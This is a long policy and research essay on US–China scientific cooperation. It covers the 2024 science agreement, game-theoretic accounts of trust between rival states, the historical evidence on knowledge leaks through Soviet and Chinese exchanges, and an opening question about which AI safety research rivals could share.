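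The protocol keeps the 2018 rules on intellectual property but does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents that result from joint work, a strange omission given the complaint about 400 patents. China IPR also found a translation problem. The English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese version uses a term for lower-level rules. In the blog's view, a minor Chinese official body could use that wording to undo the ownership provisions.

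### Two years under the new terms

The American side cut much of what the agreement depends on soon after the signing. Marco Rubio, one of the Senate's leading critics of scientific cooperation with China, became secretary of state in January 2025, which put him in charge of the department that reviews proposals. By the end of April, the press had reported that the department would close the office that handles bilateral science agreements. China IPR proposed replacing it with an office shared by the State Department, the White House's science office and the patent office. The new office could also review what each agreement had achieved.

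Money also became scarcer. Seligsohn and Kennedy (2025) called the cuts to American science agencies the largest threat to the country's scientific progress. They pointed to new guidance that bars researchers from sharing NIH grant money with foreign collaborators. An American university with an NIH grant to study diabetes in both countries, for example, could no longer pay the Chinese laboratory for its half of the work. Both governments had meanwhile widened their export controls, which in Seligsohn and Kennedy's view now affected every field of research.

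Chinese official media have continued to describe the agreement as alive. In May 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN published *Shifting tech landscape*, a survey of scientific contacts between the two countries. It mentions a teachers' seminar in Fujian, a visit by Yale students to Renmin University in Beijing, engineering events in Hong Kong and unofficial dialogues on drones and AI safety. It names no research project between two government agencies, the only kind the agreement now covers. Agencies may have continued older projects without publicity, but the article was about how science dialogue had survived, so CGTN had good reason to mention a new project if it knew of one.

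The agreement was therefore in force in 2026, but there was little public sign that anyone was using it. The 1972 agreements that survived the sanctions of the early 1980s declined in a similar way.

### Why an AI safety programme would need its own agreement

Before the American agency that tests AI models could sign a protocol with a Chinese counterpart under the 2024 terms, officials who believe the agreement excludes AI would have to approve the project. Even with their approval, companies would have no standing, because the agreement covers only governments. That would be a problem because companies build most frontier models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. An American company might also be reluctant to send staff to a project in China without the protection that officials get.

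The default on publication would also cause trouble, because information from joint projects is normally open to everyone unless the partners agree otherwise. This suits a general method for making models more reliable, but publishing the results of tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could help people trying to build one.

The data annex would be more useful. Two agencies could use something like it to exchange reports of AI accidents, much as health agencies report new flu strains, without showing each other any models. The reviewers might object to that too, since an incident report can still reveal how a system failed.

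The two governments could in principle add AI safety to the agreement by mutual consent. That would reopen a text that took 16 months to settle and give critics in Congress another chance to attack all of it, including the earthquake and flu work. A separate agreement would not expose that work to attack. The 1998 nuclear agreement is a precedent, because it set up joint safety work in a field with obvious military uses. But it also laid the groundwork for American nuclear firms to do business in China, which gave it support in the United States that an AI safety agreement would lack.

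Congress could still intervene. H.R. 5245 had not become law when the two governments signed the 2024 protocol, but its notice requirement covered any science agreement with China, defined broadly enough to include a memorandum on AI testing. Under a similar law, the secretary of state would have to explain to both foreign affairs committees how a joint AI project could avoid passing on technology that might help China's military.

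## Does joint research make rival governments trust each other?

The science agreement that Carter and Deng signed in 1979 affirmed that scientific cooperation could strengthen friendly relations. Neither government gave up much by signing, so political scientists who study trust would doubt that either learned anything from it about the other's intentions.

These scholars use "trust" narrowly, to mean how likely one state thinks it is that another is trustworthy. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate than cheat a cooperating partner, while an untrustworthy state would rather cheat. The two can look alike to other states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to run risks for the sake of cooperation. So a government should change its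 mind about a rival only when the rival does something an untrustworthy state would probably have refused to do.

### Counting the rivals who would sign

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. Among 100 rivals that look the same from outside, 40 would then be trustworthy and 60 would not. All 40 trustworthy rivals sign a research accord. If signing requires little sacrifice, 90% of the untrustworthy ones (54) sign too. Then 40 of the 94 signatories are trustworthy, so seeing its rival sign should raise the government's estimate from 40% to about 43%.

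If the accord demanded something an untrustworthy state would hate to give, such as access to a weapons site, perhaps only 20% of the 60 would sign. Then 40 of the 52 signatories would be trustworthy, and the belief would rise to about 77%. In general, if p is the belief beforehand and q is the chance that an untrustworthy state would sign:

belief afterwards = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

These numbers illustrate the reasoning but can't settle a real case, because nobody can measure how often a hypothetical untrustworthy state would sign an agreement. The reasoning does show that signing an accord that demands little of its signatories is weak evidence that a state can be trusted.

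Small acts can still build trust when they are repeated. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) formalised the common intuition that small first gestures build trust, and found that they could overcome mistrust even among many players. Suppose an accord obliges each side to hand over a full set of earthquake records every year, and an untrustworthy state would do so 80% of the time. After five years, about 20 of the 60 untrustworthy rivals (60 × 0.8⁵) would still have a clean record, alongside all 40 trustworthy ones. The government should then put the chance that its rival is trustworthy at about 67%. Counting the original signature as well raises this only to 69%.

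This assumes that the five tests are independent, meaning that an untrustworthy state decides each year whether to cheat, but it may decide only once. If it wants a good reputation to exploit later, or sees no reason to hide its earthquake records, it will hand them over every year. Five years without cheating are then no stronger evidence than one, and the belief that the state is trustworthy stays at about 45%.

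The calculation also assumes that trustworthy states always meet their obligations. Even willing partners sometimes failed to under the 1972 agreements, when letters took months to arrive and a shipment of electrodes got lost. If a trustworthy state meets each obligation only 90% of the time, five years without a miss raise the belief that the rival is trustworthy to 55%, not 67%. If the rival misses an obligation in one of the five years, the belief falls to 35%, below its starting level.

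### How big the first step has to be

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a fuller version of Kydd's model and tested it in a laboratory. Two players play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each whether to cooperate. In the second round of the experiment, a trustworthy player earns $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperates, and nothing if only the partner cheats. An untrustworthy player instead earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for cheating a cooperative partner. The first-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2, which sets how much is at stake.

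With these payoffs, a trustworthy player should cooperate in the second round only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be trustworthy. A small rise in a government's trust, from 40% to 43% or 45%, would therefore not change what it does, but a rise to 67% would.

An untrustworthy player has a reason to behave well at first, because it can then cheat a partner who has come to trust it. Suppose again that the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner is 40%. If the two rounds matter equally, behaving well in the first costs the untrustworthy player 33 cents, and it costs proportionately less if the first round matters less. In return it gets a 40% chance of an extra 67 cents later, worth about 27 cents. It will therefore behave well in the first round only if that round matters less than 80% as much as the second. A trustworthy player gives up no chance to cheat, so it would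 accept a first round that matters up to four times as much as the second.

Less trust calls for a smaller first step. If each state sees a 10% chance that the other is trustworthy, the same arithmetic gives a first round worth between 20% and 25% of the second. From results like this, Kydd (2007) argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that even states that strongly mistrust each other can cooperate, provided they are trustworthy. But the range is narrow, and two governments would have to find it without knowing exactly how much they trust each other. If an accord on earthquake research matters a hundredth as much as a missile treaty, it falls well below that range.

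Offensive realists, who think states must always assume the worst of each other, say that in practice a gesture is almost always either so safe that hostile states will make it too, or so dangerous that nobody will. Yoder and Haynes tested this claim in a game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. Software paired the players at random, told each one whether they were trustworthy, and announced the chance (a third, a half or two-thirds) that any player was trustworthy. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

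Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. Pairs of trustworthy players ended up cooperating most often when the first round's stakes were moderate. About half of all players were trustworthy, and they made under 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Untrustworthy players must therefore have cooperated more than two-thirds as often as trustworthy ones at the lowest stakes, but less than a fifth as often at the highest. Players' confidence in a cooperative partner rose more when cooperation had been risky.

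The effect was much weaker than the model predicted. When players knew that only a third of them were trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Diplomats may be shrewder than students playing strangers for small sums, and they have years to learn about each other. But Yoder and Haynes had deliberately designed the game to favour cooperation. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust they tested, the model predicted that trustworthy pairs would always cooperate in the second round.

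Kydd's argument fits the earlier history fairly well. The 1972 agreements required so little of either side that signing them proved almost nothing, and the goodwill of that summer was gone by the end of the decade. Apollo–Soyuz cost far more, but a government with bad intentions would also have wanted the prestige, and relations were worsening again within months. Moscow's admission of American seismologists in 1986 was a costlier signal in Kydd's sense, because the Soviet military strongly opposed it, and Washington later dropped its accusation of "likely" cheating on the test limit. The 2024 renewal of the US–China science agreement obliged neither side to start a project, and its American critics saw no proof of Chinese goodwill in it. The fit across all four cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it is easy to judge how costly a signal was once you know how the other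 side received it.

### What cheap cooperation could still do

Kydd's theory is about evidence of intentions, but cooperation that risks little might improve relations without providing any. Officials who work with a rival may learn how it operates, including who can approve what and why a reply takes three months. They could then more easily tell an administrative mistake from a deliberate breach, so one missed year in the earthquake records example would do less damage.

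There is good evidence that joint research helps rivals learn about each other. NASA's engineers, for instance, came to understand how the Soviets tested spacecraft and why some Soviet flights had failed. But knowing a rival better will increase trust only if the rival is trustworthy. According to Kydd, the Soviet government was not, so most of the suspicion it aroused during the Cold War was well founded. If he is right, even a perfect understanding of Soviet aims would not have made American officials trust Moscow more.

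#### Experts who think alike

Scientists from rival states may also come to describe a problem in the same way. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, called a network of such experts an "epistemic community". Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. The nuclear physicists who met at Pugwash and agreed that missile defences were dangerous nearly fit this description.

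In Haas's account, the process begins when officials face a technical problem they do not understand, such as a threat to the ozone layer, and ask experts for advice. The experts explain how the problem works and what each choice would lead to, which can change what the officials think their country's interests are. If officials in several countries listen to members of the same expert community, their policies converge. Experts who gain posts in ministries and international secretariats can sustain cooperation even after the balance of power that first favoured it has changed.

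The special issue covered five of these communities, in trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer and food aid, and two looser groups, one of bank regulators and one of economists. Its articles compared policymakers' beliefs and actions over time, and between countries where experts were active and countries where they were not. In several cases the experts framed the issue before negotiations began and got the outcome they preferred.

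Haas cautioned that the influence of experts depends heavily on the distribution of power between states. John Ikenberry found that the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. AI is a subject of political conflict between Washington and Beijing.

The evidence is also thinner than the idea's fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had not developed much since 1992 and that most research on it consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies can show how experts mattered in particular cases, but they give little idea of how often experts fail, since few scholars would choose to write about a group that every government ignored.

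Haas's theory was about expert information rather than trust. He wrote that the information experts supply does not consist of "guesses about others' intentions". American and Soviet seismologists could agree on how Kazakh rock carries a shock wave without either government learning whether the other planned to cheat. Their agreement made cheating easier to detect, so each government had less need to trust the other.

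#### From colleagues to governments

Participants in scientific exchanges talk most about personal ties as a way to build trust, but hardly anyone has measured how those ties affect governments. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust, but he focuses on Gorbachev's choices. Western governments came to trust Gorbachev partly because he released dissidents from internal exile and loosened emigration rules, which no exchange of laboratory staff could have done. Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, distinguish trust between individual leaders from general confidence in the international system. Regular scientific meetings might add to that general confidence by making contact between rivals feel normal, though this is conjecture.

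A scientist's trust in a foreign colleague affects policy only after several other people have been persuaded. She usually trusts the colleague to be honest about data, but the colleague has no control over their country's weapons. She has to persuade her own officials, who may suspect that her foreign friends have charmed her. The officials then have to persuade a leader, and the next leader may know none of these people. American technical agencies had this problem in the early 1980s, when they wanted to resume work with the Soviets but had no say in the decision.

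Sometimes a scientist can skip most of these steps. Velikhov could press Gorbachev directly to admit American seismologists, and some Pugwash participants had access to the circle around Brezhnev. These scientists needed their own leader's trust, which they had earned at home, but they did not need their government to trust the other one.

### Do better relations follow the science?

Statistics could provide stronger evidence than case studies if they showed that relations improve after scientific ties form. But states on friendlier terms sign more agreements with each other. China signed its first ones in the 1950s with other communist countries and turned to scientifically advanced nations only in the late 1970s, as its relations with the West thawed. Its government has now signed 118 agreements on scientific cooperation, according to Yicai Global's *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another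 Five Years*. Comparing these partners with the rest of the world would probably show that they have better relations with China, but not whether the agreements contributed.

The clearest findings are about the reverse effect, of politics on science. In 2023 China began admitting citizens of some countries without visas, and it added countries in phases. In *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) compared changes in collaboration with countries already on the list to changes with countries not yet on it, which removes any trend common to both groups. They concluded that the policy increased collaboration. However, China chose the order, and it may have started with countries with which its relations were already improving.

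*Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) counts the papers that Chinese, American and EU scientists wrote with one another between 2016 and 2021. US–China papers declined, while US–EU and China–EU papers showed no similar drop. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, when the US government was accusing China of violating intellectual property norms. Wagner and Cai conclude that political tension contributed more to the decline than the pandemic did.

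Scientific collaboration between the United States and China grew in the 2000s, but it did not prevent relations between their governments from worsening in the following decade. *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (2014) describes a sustained growth in co-authored papers that had no precedent among America's partners. Its explanations include China's research spending, the growing number of Chinese scientists with a foreign education, and changes in the databases that count papers, but not goodwill between the governments. Yicai Global reports that around a third of American research on telecommunications and computer science between 2017 and 2021 involved collaboration with China. The two governments started a trade war in those same years, though relations might have been even worse without the joint research.

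Some writers claim, without testing it, that joint research affects political relations. *Iran's scientific dominance and the emergence of South-East Asian countries* (2016), a study of research in the Persian Gulf, suggests that scientific collaboration may help shape political relations. Its example is a $600 billion trade agreement between China and Iran, but both countries had obvious commercial reasons to sign it.

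A Granger test is a common way to test which of two things comes first. It checks whether adding one series' past values improves predictions of another series based on its own past. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026) applies the test to co-authorship between 2001 and 2024, with lags of one to six years, to determine whether China's growing participation came before changes in the worldwide network of co-authors. It does not test relations between governments. Doing so would be difficult because, with one observation a year for 24 years and a lag of six years, an equation for two series has to estimate 13 numbers from 18 usable years.

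Researchers would also need a sound measure of relations between countries. They usually measure how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds that after the 1960s this has an average correlation of only 0.06 with a measure built from events between pairs of countries, where 1 would be perfect agreement. UN votes mostly reflect where a country stands in the world as a whole, so similar voting among countries with science agreements would be very weak evidence that any two of them trusted each other.

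Economists who study trade and war have faced the same problem, since friendly countries also trade more. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* addresses it by using improvements in air transport relative to shipping between 1962 and 2014. Better aircraft raised trade most between countries far apart by sea but close by air, whether or not they were friendly. The extra trade significantly reduced the likelihood and intensity of military conflict.

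The result may not extend to the kind of rivals that sign research accords. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito found that trade ties were associated with fewer military disputes between two democracies, but that the link was weak or almost absent when one country was authoritarian. Governments have far more money at stake in trade than in science exchanges, so it would be surprising if exchanges reduced conflict with an authoritarian rival when trade did little.

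Data exist to test directly whether science agreements improve relations between governments. *B-STA-R*, a public dataset, lists more than 1,138 bilateral agreements between 1937 and 2020, with the dates governments signed them and the dates they took effect. Nobody seems to have published a study that matches those dates with a good measure of relations and also accounts for friendly governments being more likely to sign. Expiry dates might make such a study possible. After a crisis, a government can quietly let an agreement lapse if it is about to expire, as Washington did in 1982, but will often leave alone one that has years to run. A researcher could compare how relations later developed between pairs of governments in each situation.

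## How much sensitive knowledge has leaked through scientific exchange?

Americans who oppose joint research with a rival usually fear that its scientists will take home something useful for weapons. This has happened. A CIA report from April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes a Soviet scientist on an American study programme who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. The CIA thought he had almost certainly gone home to work on something similar.

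One such case is weak evidence about whether exchanges are worth the risk. That depends on how common leaks were and how much Moscow could get by spying, smuggling or buying instead. The Soviet evidence is unusually good because a KGB officer gave the West records from his service. Those records suggest that scientific exchange supplied only a small part of what Moscow valued most. The figures have serious flaws, though, and nothing comparable exists for China.

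### How Moscow collected

Soviet design bureaus in 12 industries sent requests for Western technology to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development. The commission turned the requests into a list of requirements, set a budget for each, and assigned them to collectors. For one requirement, it budgeted more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle.

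This description comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public paper that updated the CIA's 1982 report. The CIA probably wrote the update too. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the paper did not identify its authors but that the recipient might find its "graphics and style familiar".

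The KGB and Soviet military intelligence did most of the collecting of Western technology, with help from East European services. The Foreign Trade Ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology also collected it. The State Committee had helped draft the 1972 environment agreement. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the committee arranged science agreements with other governments to gain access to new technology from Western universities and companies. When it couldn't get something openly, it asked the intelligence services to steal it.

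Some of the visits that followed the 1972 summit were partly intelligence operations. In *Duping the Soviets* (1996), Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the Nixon administration and later on Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes that about a third of a 100-member Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. He also writes that a guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In another case he describes, senior figures from the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before they arrived to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm. The request was legal, and they timed it so that the Defense Department could not object.

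Weiss also reports that American counterintelligence suspected one of the Apollo–Soyuz cosmonauts of being a KGB officer. He doesn't say what the man learned, and the CIA's head of science had told senators in 1975 that the Soviets would gain little from the flight. The other stories are good evidence that Soviet intelligence used the exchanges, but they too show almost nothing about what it gained.

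The most damaging known losses happened outside scientific exchange. William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence company, became friends with a neighbour who was a Polish intelligence officer. Over three years Bell sold him more than 20 classified reports, some on radar for fighters and bombers, for $110,000. The Soviet Union also gained from legal trade, buying two floating dry docks for civilian use and then giving them to its navy. The navy had no other docks in its northern or Pacific fleets that could take its new aircraft carriers.

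### What share came through open science?

The CIA's 1982 report said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant technology Moscow acquired, but it gave no figure for scientific exchanges. Its analysts thought legal sources also mattered, because Soviet engineers often needed to combine what they had read or bought with what they had stolen. The report appeared while the Reagan administration was asking for stricter export controls, so the CIA had reason to stress the size of the problem. Some of the evidence is only resemblance, such as the observation that a Soviet airliner looked much like a Boeing 747.

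In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, warned American scientists of a conflict between open science and national security. The national academies then set up a panel to study the matter, and six members with top-level security clearances met intelligence officials twice. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reports that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70% of Soviet acquisitions of Western technology. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and a "very small percentage" came from exchanges of scientists and students.

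Those figures come from one senior intelligence official, who had suggested them publicly. The subpanel agreed with him but had no independent count. Its members also noted that intelligence agencies had concentrated on the bigger losses and had not looked closely at open scientific channels, apart from visitors from communist countries. The full panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), concluded that universities and open science were the source of "very little" of the problem. Universities had much to lose from new controls, so a panel led by a former university president could be expected to favor that conclusion. Still, its members with security clearances had seen secret evidence, and the CIA's own report suggested the same thing.

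#### The Farewell papers

The American government already had much better evidence, though the public didn't know it. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov evaluated stolen technology for the KGB. In 1981 he began photographing documents for French intelligence, which code-named him "Farewell". He supplied about 4,000 documents. French President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him that July.

The 1985 paper almost certainly draws on Vetrov's documents. It gives the share of requirements that each group of collectors met in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the Soviets' own judgement of which acquisitions mattered most to their military research:

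| Estimate | Intelligence services | Trade and open sources | Scientific exchange or academic collectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA report, April 1982 | "overwhelming majority" | the remainder | no figure |
| Deutch and colleagues | about 70% | most of the other 20–30% | "very small percentage" |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, all requirements met | 60–70% | Foreign Trade Ministry, about 15% | about 20% |
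| Office of the Secretary of Defense, most significant acquisitions | about 90% | Foreign Trade Ministry, 9% | about 5% |

The 1985 shares add up to more than 100% in places because several agencies could help meet one requirement. "Academic collectors" here means the Academy of Sciences, the State Committee for Science and Technology and a committee for foreign economic relations.

Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviets met more than 3,500 collection requirements and judged 5% to 10% of them, or roughly 175 to 350, the most significant. If academic collectors supplied 5% of those, they made about 9 to 18 important acquisitions in five years from the whole Western world. These included information on composite materials for missiles and acoustic data that helped in developing submarine sonar.

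#### How the Soviet figures could be wrong

Soviet officials had a motive to exaggerate their successes to their superiors, and a later National Academies panel warned that they might have done so in the Farewell papers. Any exaggeration probably affects the totals more than the shares, unless one service exaggerated more than the others. That could have happened, because the KGB and military intelligence competed with each other and with the academic collectors.

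A bigger problem is that the 1985 figures divide acquisitions by who collected them, not by where the knowledge came from. Soviet officials listed at least 35 scientific conferences as useful sources. The most valuable one, on radar, helped Soviet engineers design circuits for satellite radars. But the collectors there were military intelligence officers, so the figures count it under the intelligence services, even though anyone in the hall could have heard the talks. The share from open science is therefore larger than the academic collectors' share suggests.

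Scientific conferences may account for only a small part of what the Soviets gained from Western technology. The Soviets estimated that the most useful conferences together saved them about 100 person-years of work. Their armour and aviation ministries alone claimed savings of more than 100,000 person-years from all the Western technology they received between 1976 and 1980. Both estimates are crude, but the errors would have to be enormous to close a thousandfold gap.

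The same figures could also overstate the role of exchanges. Academic collectors visited laboratories, but they also attended business meetings and gathered published documents, and only a fraction of their contacts took place under agreements like those of 1972. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 Western documents that Moscow acquired each year were unclassified. NASA's published reports were Moscow's most important unclassified source on aerospace, and a Soviet engineer could read them without a joint project.

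Weiss says the KGB's technology officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements, but the 1985 paper says that all collectors together met about a third each year. The two figures may cover different periods. Weiss, writing more than a decade later, may also have misremembered the finding that intelligence services accounted for 60–70% of the requirements that were met. The lower figure of about a third is probably safer.

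The US government used the 1985 paper to argue for stricter controls. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, as saying that the United States was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". But his own department's figures were a stronger argument for policing trade than for policing laboratories. The Soviet Union had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microchips, most of them through smugglers and dealers. According to the 1985 paper, this equipment did much to narrow the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years.

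### Why the count of leaks is a minimum

A visiting scientist who learns something sensitive in conversation leaves no trace, whereas a missing classified report leaves a gap in a file and a smuggled machine leaves a shipping record. Investigators can count only the cases they find, and before 1982 they had barely looked for leaks through conversation. Deutch and colleagues compared the search to finding a needle in a haystack, and added that even a confirmed loss would be very hard to trace to a particular Soviet weapon.

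Some Soviet visitors strayed outside their agreed field or evaded travel limits, and a few took part in intelligence drops or tried to examine locked containers. No evidence emerged that this misconduct caused a significant loss. This reassured the subpanel only a little, because its members also heard that Soviet interest in universities was growing. The 1985 paper supports that worry. Over the period it covers, the number of American academic centres on Soviet lists rose from about 20 to more than 60, and the Soviets mostly wanted applied engineering from them.

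The leaks that investigators find are a minimum for how much knowledge got out, but not for the harm it did, because Soviet engineers had to absorb what the collectors brought them before they could benefit from it. Reported gains can also be too high. The Soviet Union may have employed 100,000 people to sift through foreign technical literature, but the subpanel doubted that this was an effective way to transfer technology.

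#### Documents and people

Engineers who obtain a blueprint may still be unable to build what it shows. Soviet factories copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept an equivalent of the American part number. In the 1985 paper, American analysts thought this method might soon run into trouble as chips became more complex. Copying a newer chip would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they fitted together, and then learning how to manufacture it. This would take more advanced Western equipment and much more time for each chip, so the analysts expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind. Weiss writes that the Soviets never obtained the design of a supercomputer and could not build one themselves.

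Practical research skill comes mostly from working beside people who have it. The Corson panel singled out the "know-how" that a visitor gains from long participation in a research project as a special concern. A government can classify a document or stop a shipment at the border, but it can't take back what a visiting chemist has learned from two years of watching experiments fail. But she takes that knowledge home to one laboratory, where she may lack the equipment and colleagues she relied on abroad, so it spreads more slowly than a document would.

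Deutch and colleagues found that exchanges between advanced researchers were fairly balanced, while those involving less skilled people favoured the Soviets more. Students have more to learn and less to teach than senior researchers do. This suggests that short meetings of experts are the safest form of exchange and long placements of junior staff the riskiest. But long placements are also how people learn to do joint research well.

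American officials managed this risk through a government committee that had advised on visitors from communist countries since the mid-1950s. It formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and found significant problems in a third of those, or roughly 2% of the total. Officials usually changed the itinerary or the topic and let the visit go ahead.

The CIA reported a much higher rate in one programme for graduate students and young faculty, where more than a third of about 50 proposals a year were completely unacceptable. The difference makes sense if these visitors proposed long research stays in fields the Soviet government had chosen, while most other visits were short or harmless. An average for all exchanges can therefore hide a small programme that leaks badly.

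### The Chinese evidence

When the Corson panel reported in 1982, the US government was helping China modernise its industry, partly because officials believed China had little ability to turn civilian technology to military use. The panel noted that the government's restrictions on Chinese students at American universities were inconsistent with that policy. By the 1990s, contacts between the two countries had reached their most sensitive institutions.

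From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They mainly studied how to guard and track nuclear material to prevent theft. In 1998 they demonstrated a system of sensors, locks and record-keeping at a nuclear institute in Beijing. As in the Soviet–American seismic work, each side could learn a method of control without seeing a bomb.

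The programme ended amid a spy scandal. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a modern warhead carried by submarines. The committee's best evidence was a Chinese document, passed to the CIA in 1995, that contained classified details of the W-88. The committee listed China's methods as espionage, close reading of unclassified publications, and extensive contact with American scientists and laboratories, but did not measure how much each had contributed.

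American intelligence agencies had tried to do so a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. They said China had also learned from contacts with scientists, conferences, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and that nobody could determine how much each source had contributed. That is the most important difference from the Soviet case, where Vetrov's documents allowed at least a rough division between sources.

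A group at Stanford University published a critique of the Cox report in December 1999. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had served on the Corson panel's intelligence subpanel, wrote the part on nuclear weapons. The group found factual errors and unsupported conclusions. Its criticism weakens the case against the exchanges, though intelligence agencies had confirmed that China engaged in espionage. The W-88 details had circulated in many offices outside the laboratories, so no one could tell from the 1995 document who had leaked them.

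The criminal case that came out of the scandal did not help establish how much had leaked either. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, with 59 offences for copying weapons files, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised to him.

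#### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, and ended it in February 2022. The department never published a full list of cases or a definition of what counted as one, so MIT Technology Review built its own database from court records. In December 2021 it reported 77 cases against 148 people, of whom about 40 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the others were outside the United States and unlikely to appear in court.

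Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned what the Justice Department called research integrity. In most of these, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or appointments, not of passing on secrets. Several cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan and of tax offences.

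The database therefore doesn't show how much American research has leaked to China. An undisclosed salary may be a sign that someone is passing on know-how, but it is not itself a leak. The cases also depend on what prosecutors looked for. Almost nine in ten defendants were of Chinese descent, so leaks by anyone else were less likely to be discovered.

The initiative's clearest espionage case involved an academic invitation. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, then pressed him for details of the company's jet engine fans. A jury convicted Xu in November 2021. The university provided cover for seeking a company's technology, and no joint research was involved. Soviet intelligence had used scientific visits in much the same way.

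### What prevention costs

The Corson panel expected broad controls on scientific communication to slow American research, raise costs for high-technology firms and make it harder to train scientists. The United States would also lose information about the Soviet Union, since American participants in the exchanges had brought home significant reports on Soviet military technology. These were mostly predictions in 1982, but since 2018 researchers have been able to measure some of the harms.

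Wagner and Cai found that the number of joint US–China papers began to fall in 2019, but this is only a first indication that research suffered, because scientists who stop working with Chinese colleagues may be just as productive with someone else. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues tested this in a 2024 PNAS paper. They compared American life scientists who had previously written papers with Chinese partners to those whose partners were in other countries. After the US National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists with undisclosed foreign ties in 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, most clearly when papers were weighted by citations.

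The comparison controls for anything that affected all internationally connected scientists equally. It can't fully control for events specific to China, such as its long border closure during the pandemic, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the investigations.

Fear probably explains part of the effect. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 42% said they were afraid of conducting research in the United States. Scientists who were afraid were probably more likely to answer, so the figure may be too high. Even so, the United States has reason to take it seriously, because it gained much of its scientific strength by attracting foreign talent.

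Controls also disadvantage the rival, which is their purpose. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality, especially in fields that the United States dominated. This is some evidence that China had been gaining something valuable from the collaboration, though mostly the normal benefit of working with good colleagues on research that both sides published.

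The two sets of costs cannot be subtracted from each other, because nobody has measured how much secret knowledge the controls protected. The Corson panel proposed a test that did not need that figure. It would restrict university research only if the technology met four conditions: it was moving quickly from basic science to application; it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production methods; its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit; and the United States was the only source, or the only other sources were friendly countries with controls as good as its own.

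If a project met all four criteria but did not justify secrecy, the panel would have let the government bar certain foreign nationals from it and would have given officials 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. The university would have kept the right to publish.

These conditions were easier to apply to the Soviet Union, which trailed in most fields, than they would be to China now. American officials could usually assume that Moscow lacked a technology the United States had. With China, they would first have to find out whether its scientists already had it, and cooperation is one way they might do so.

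## Which AI safety research could rivals share without giving away capabilities?

The Corson panel set conditions for when university research was too useful to the Soviet military to stay open. Bucknall and colleagues try to do something similar for AI safety research. They take four areas where scientists or governments have already proposed joint work (verification research, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations) and judge how far each would expose the partners to four risks.

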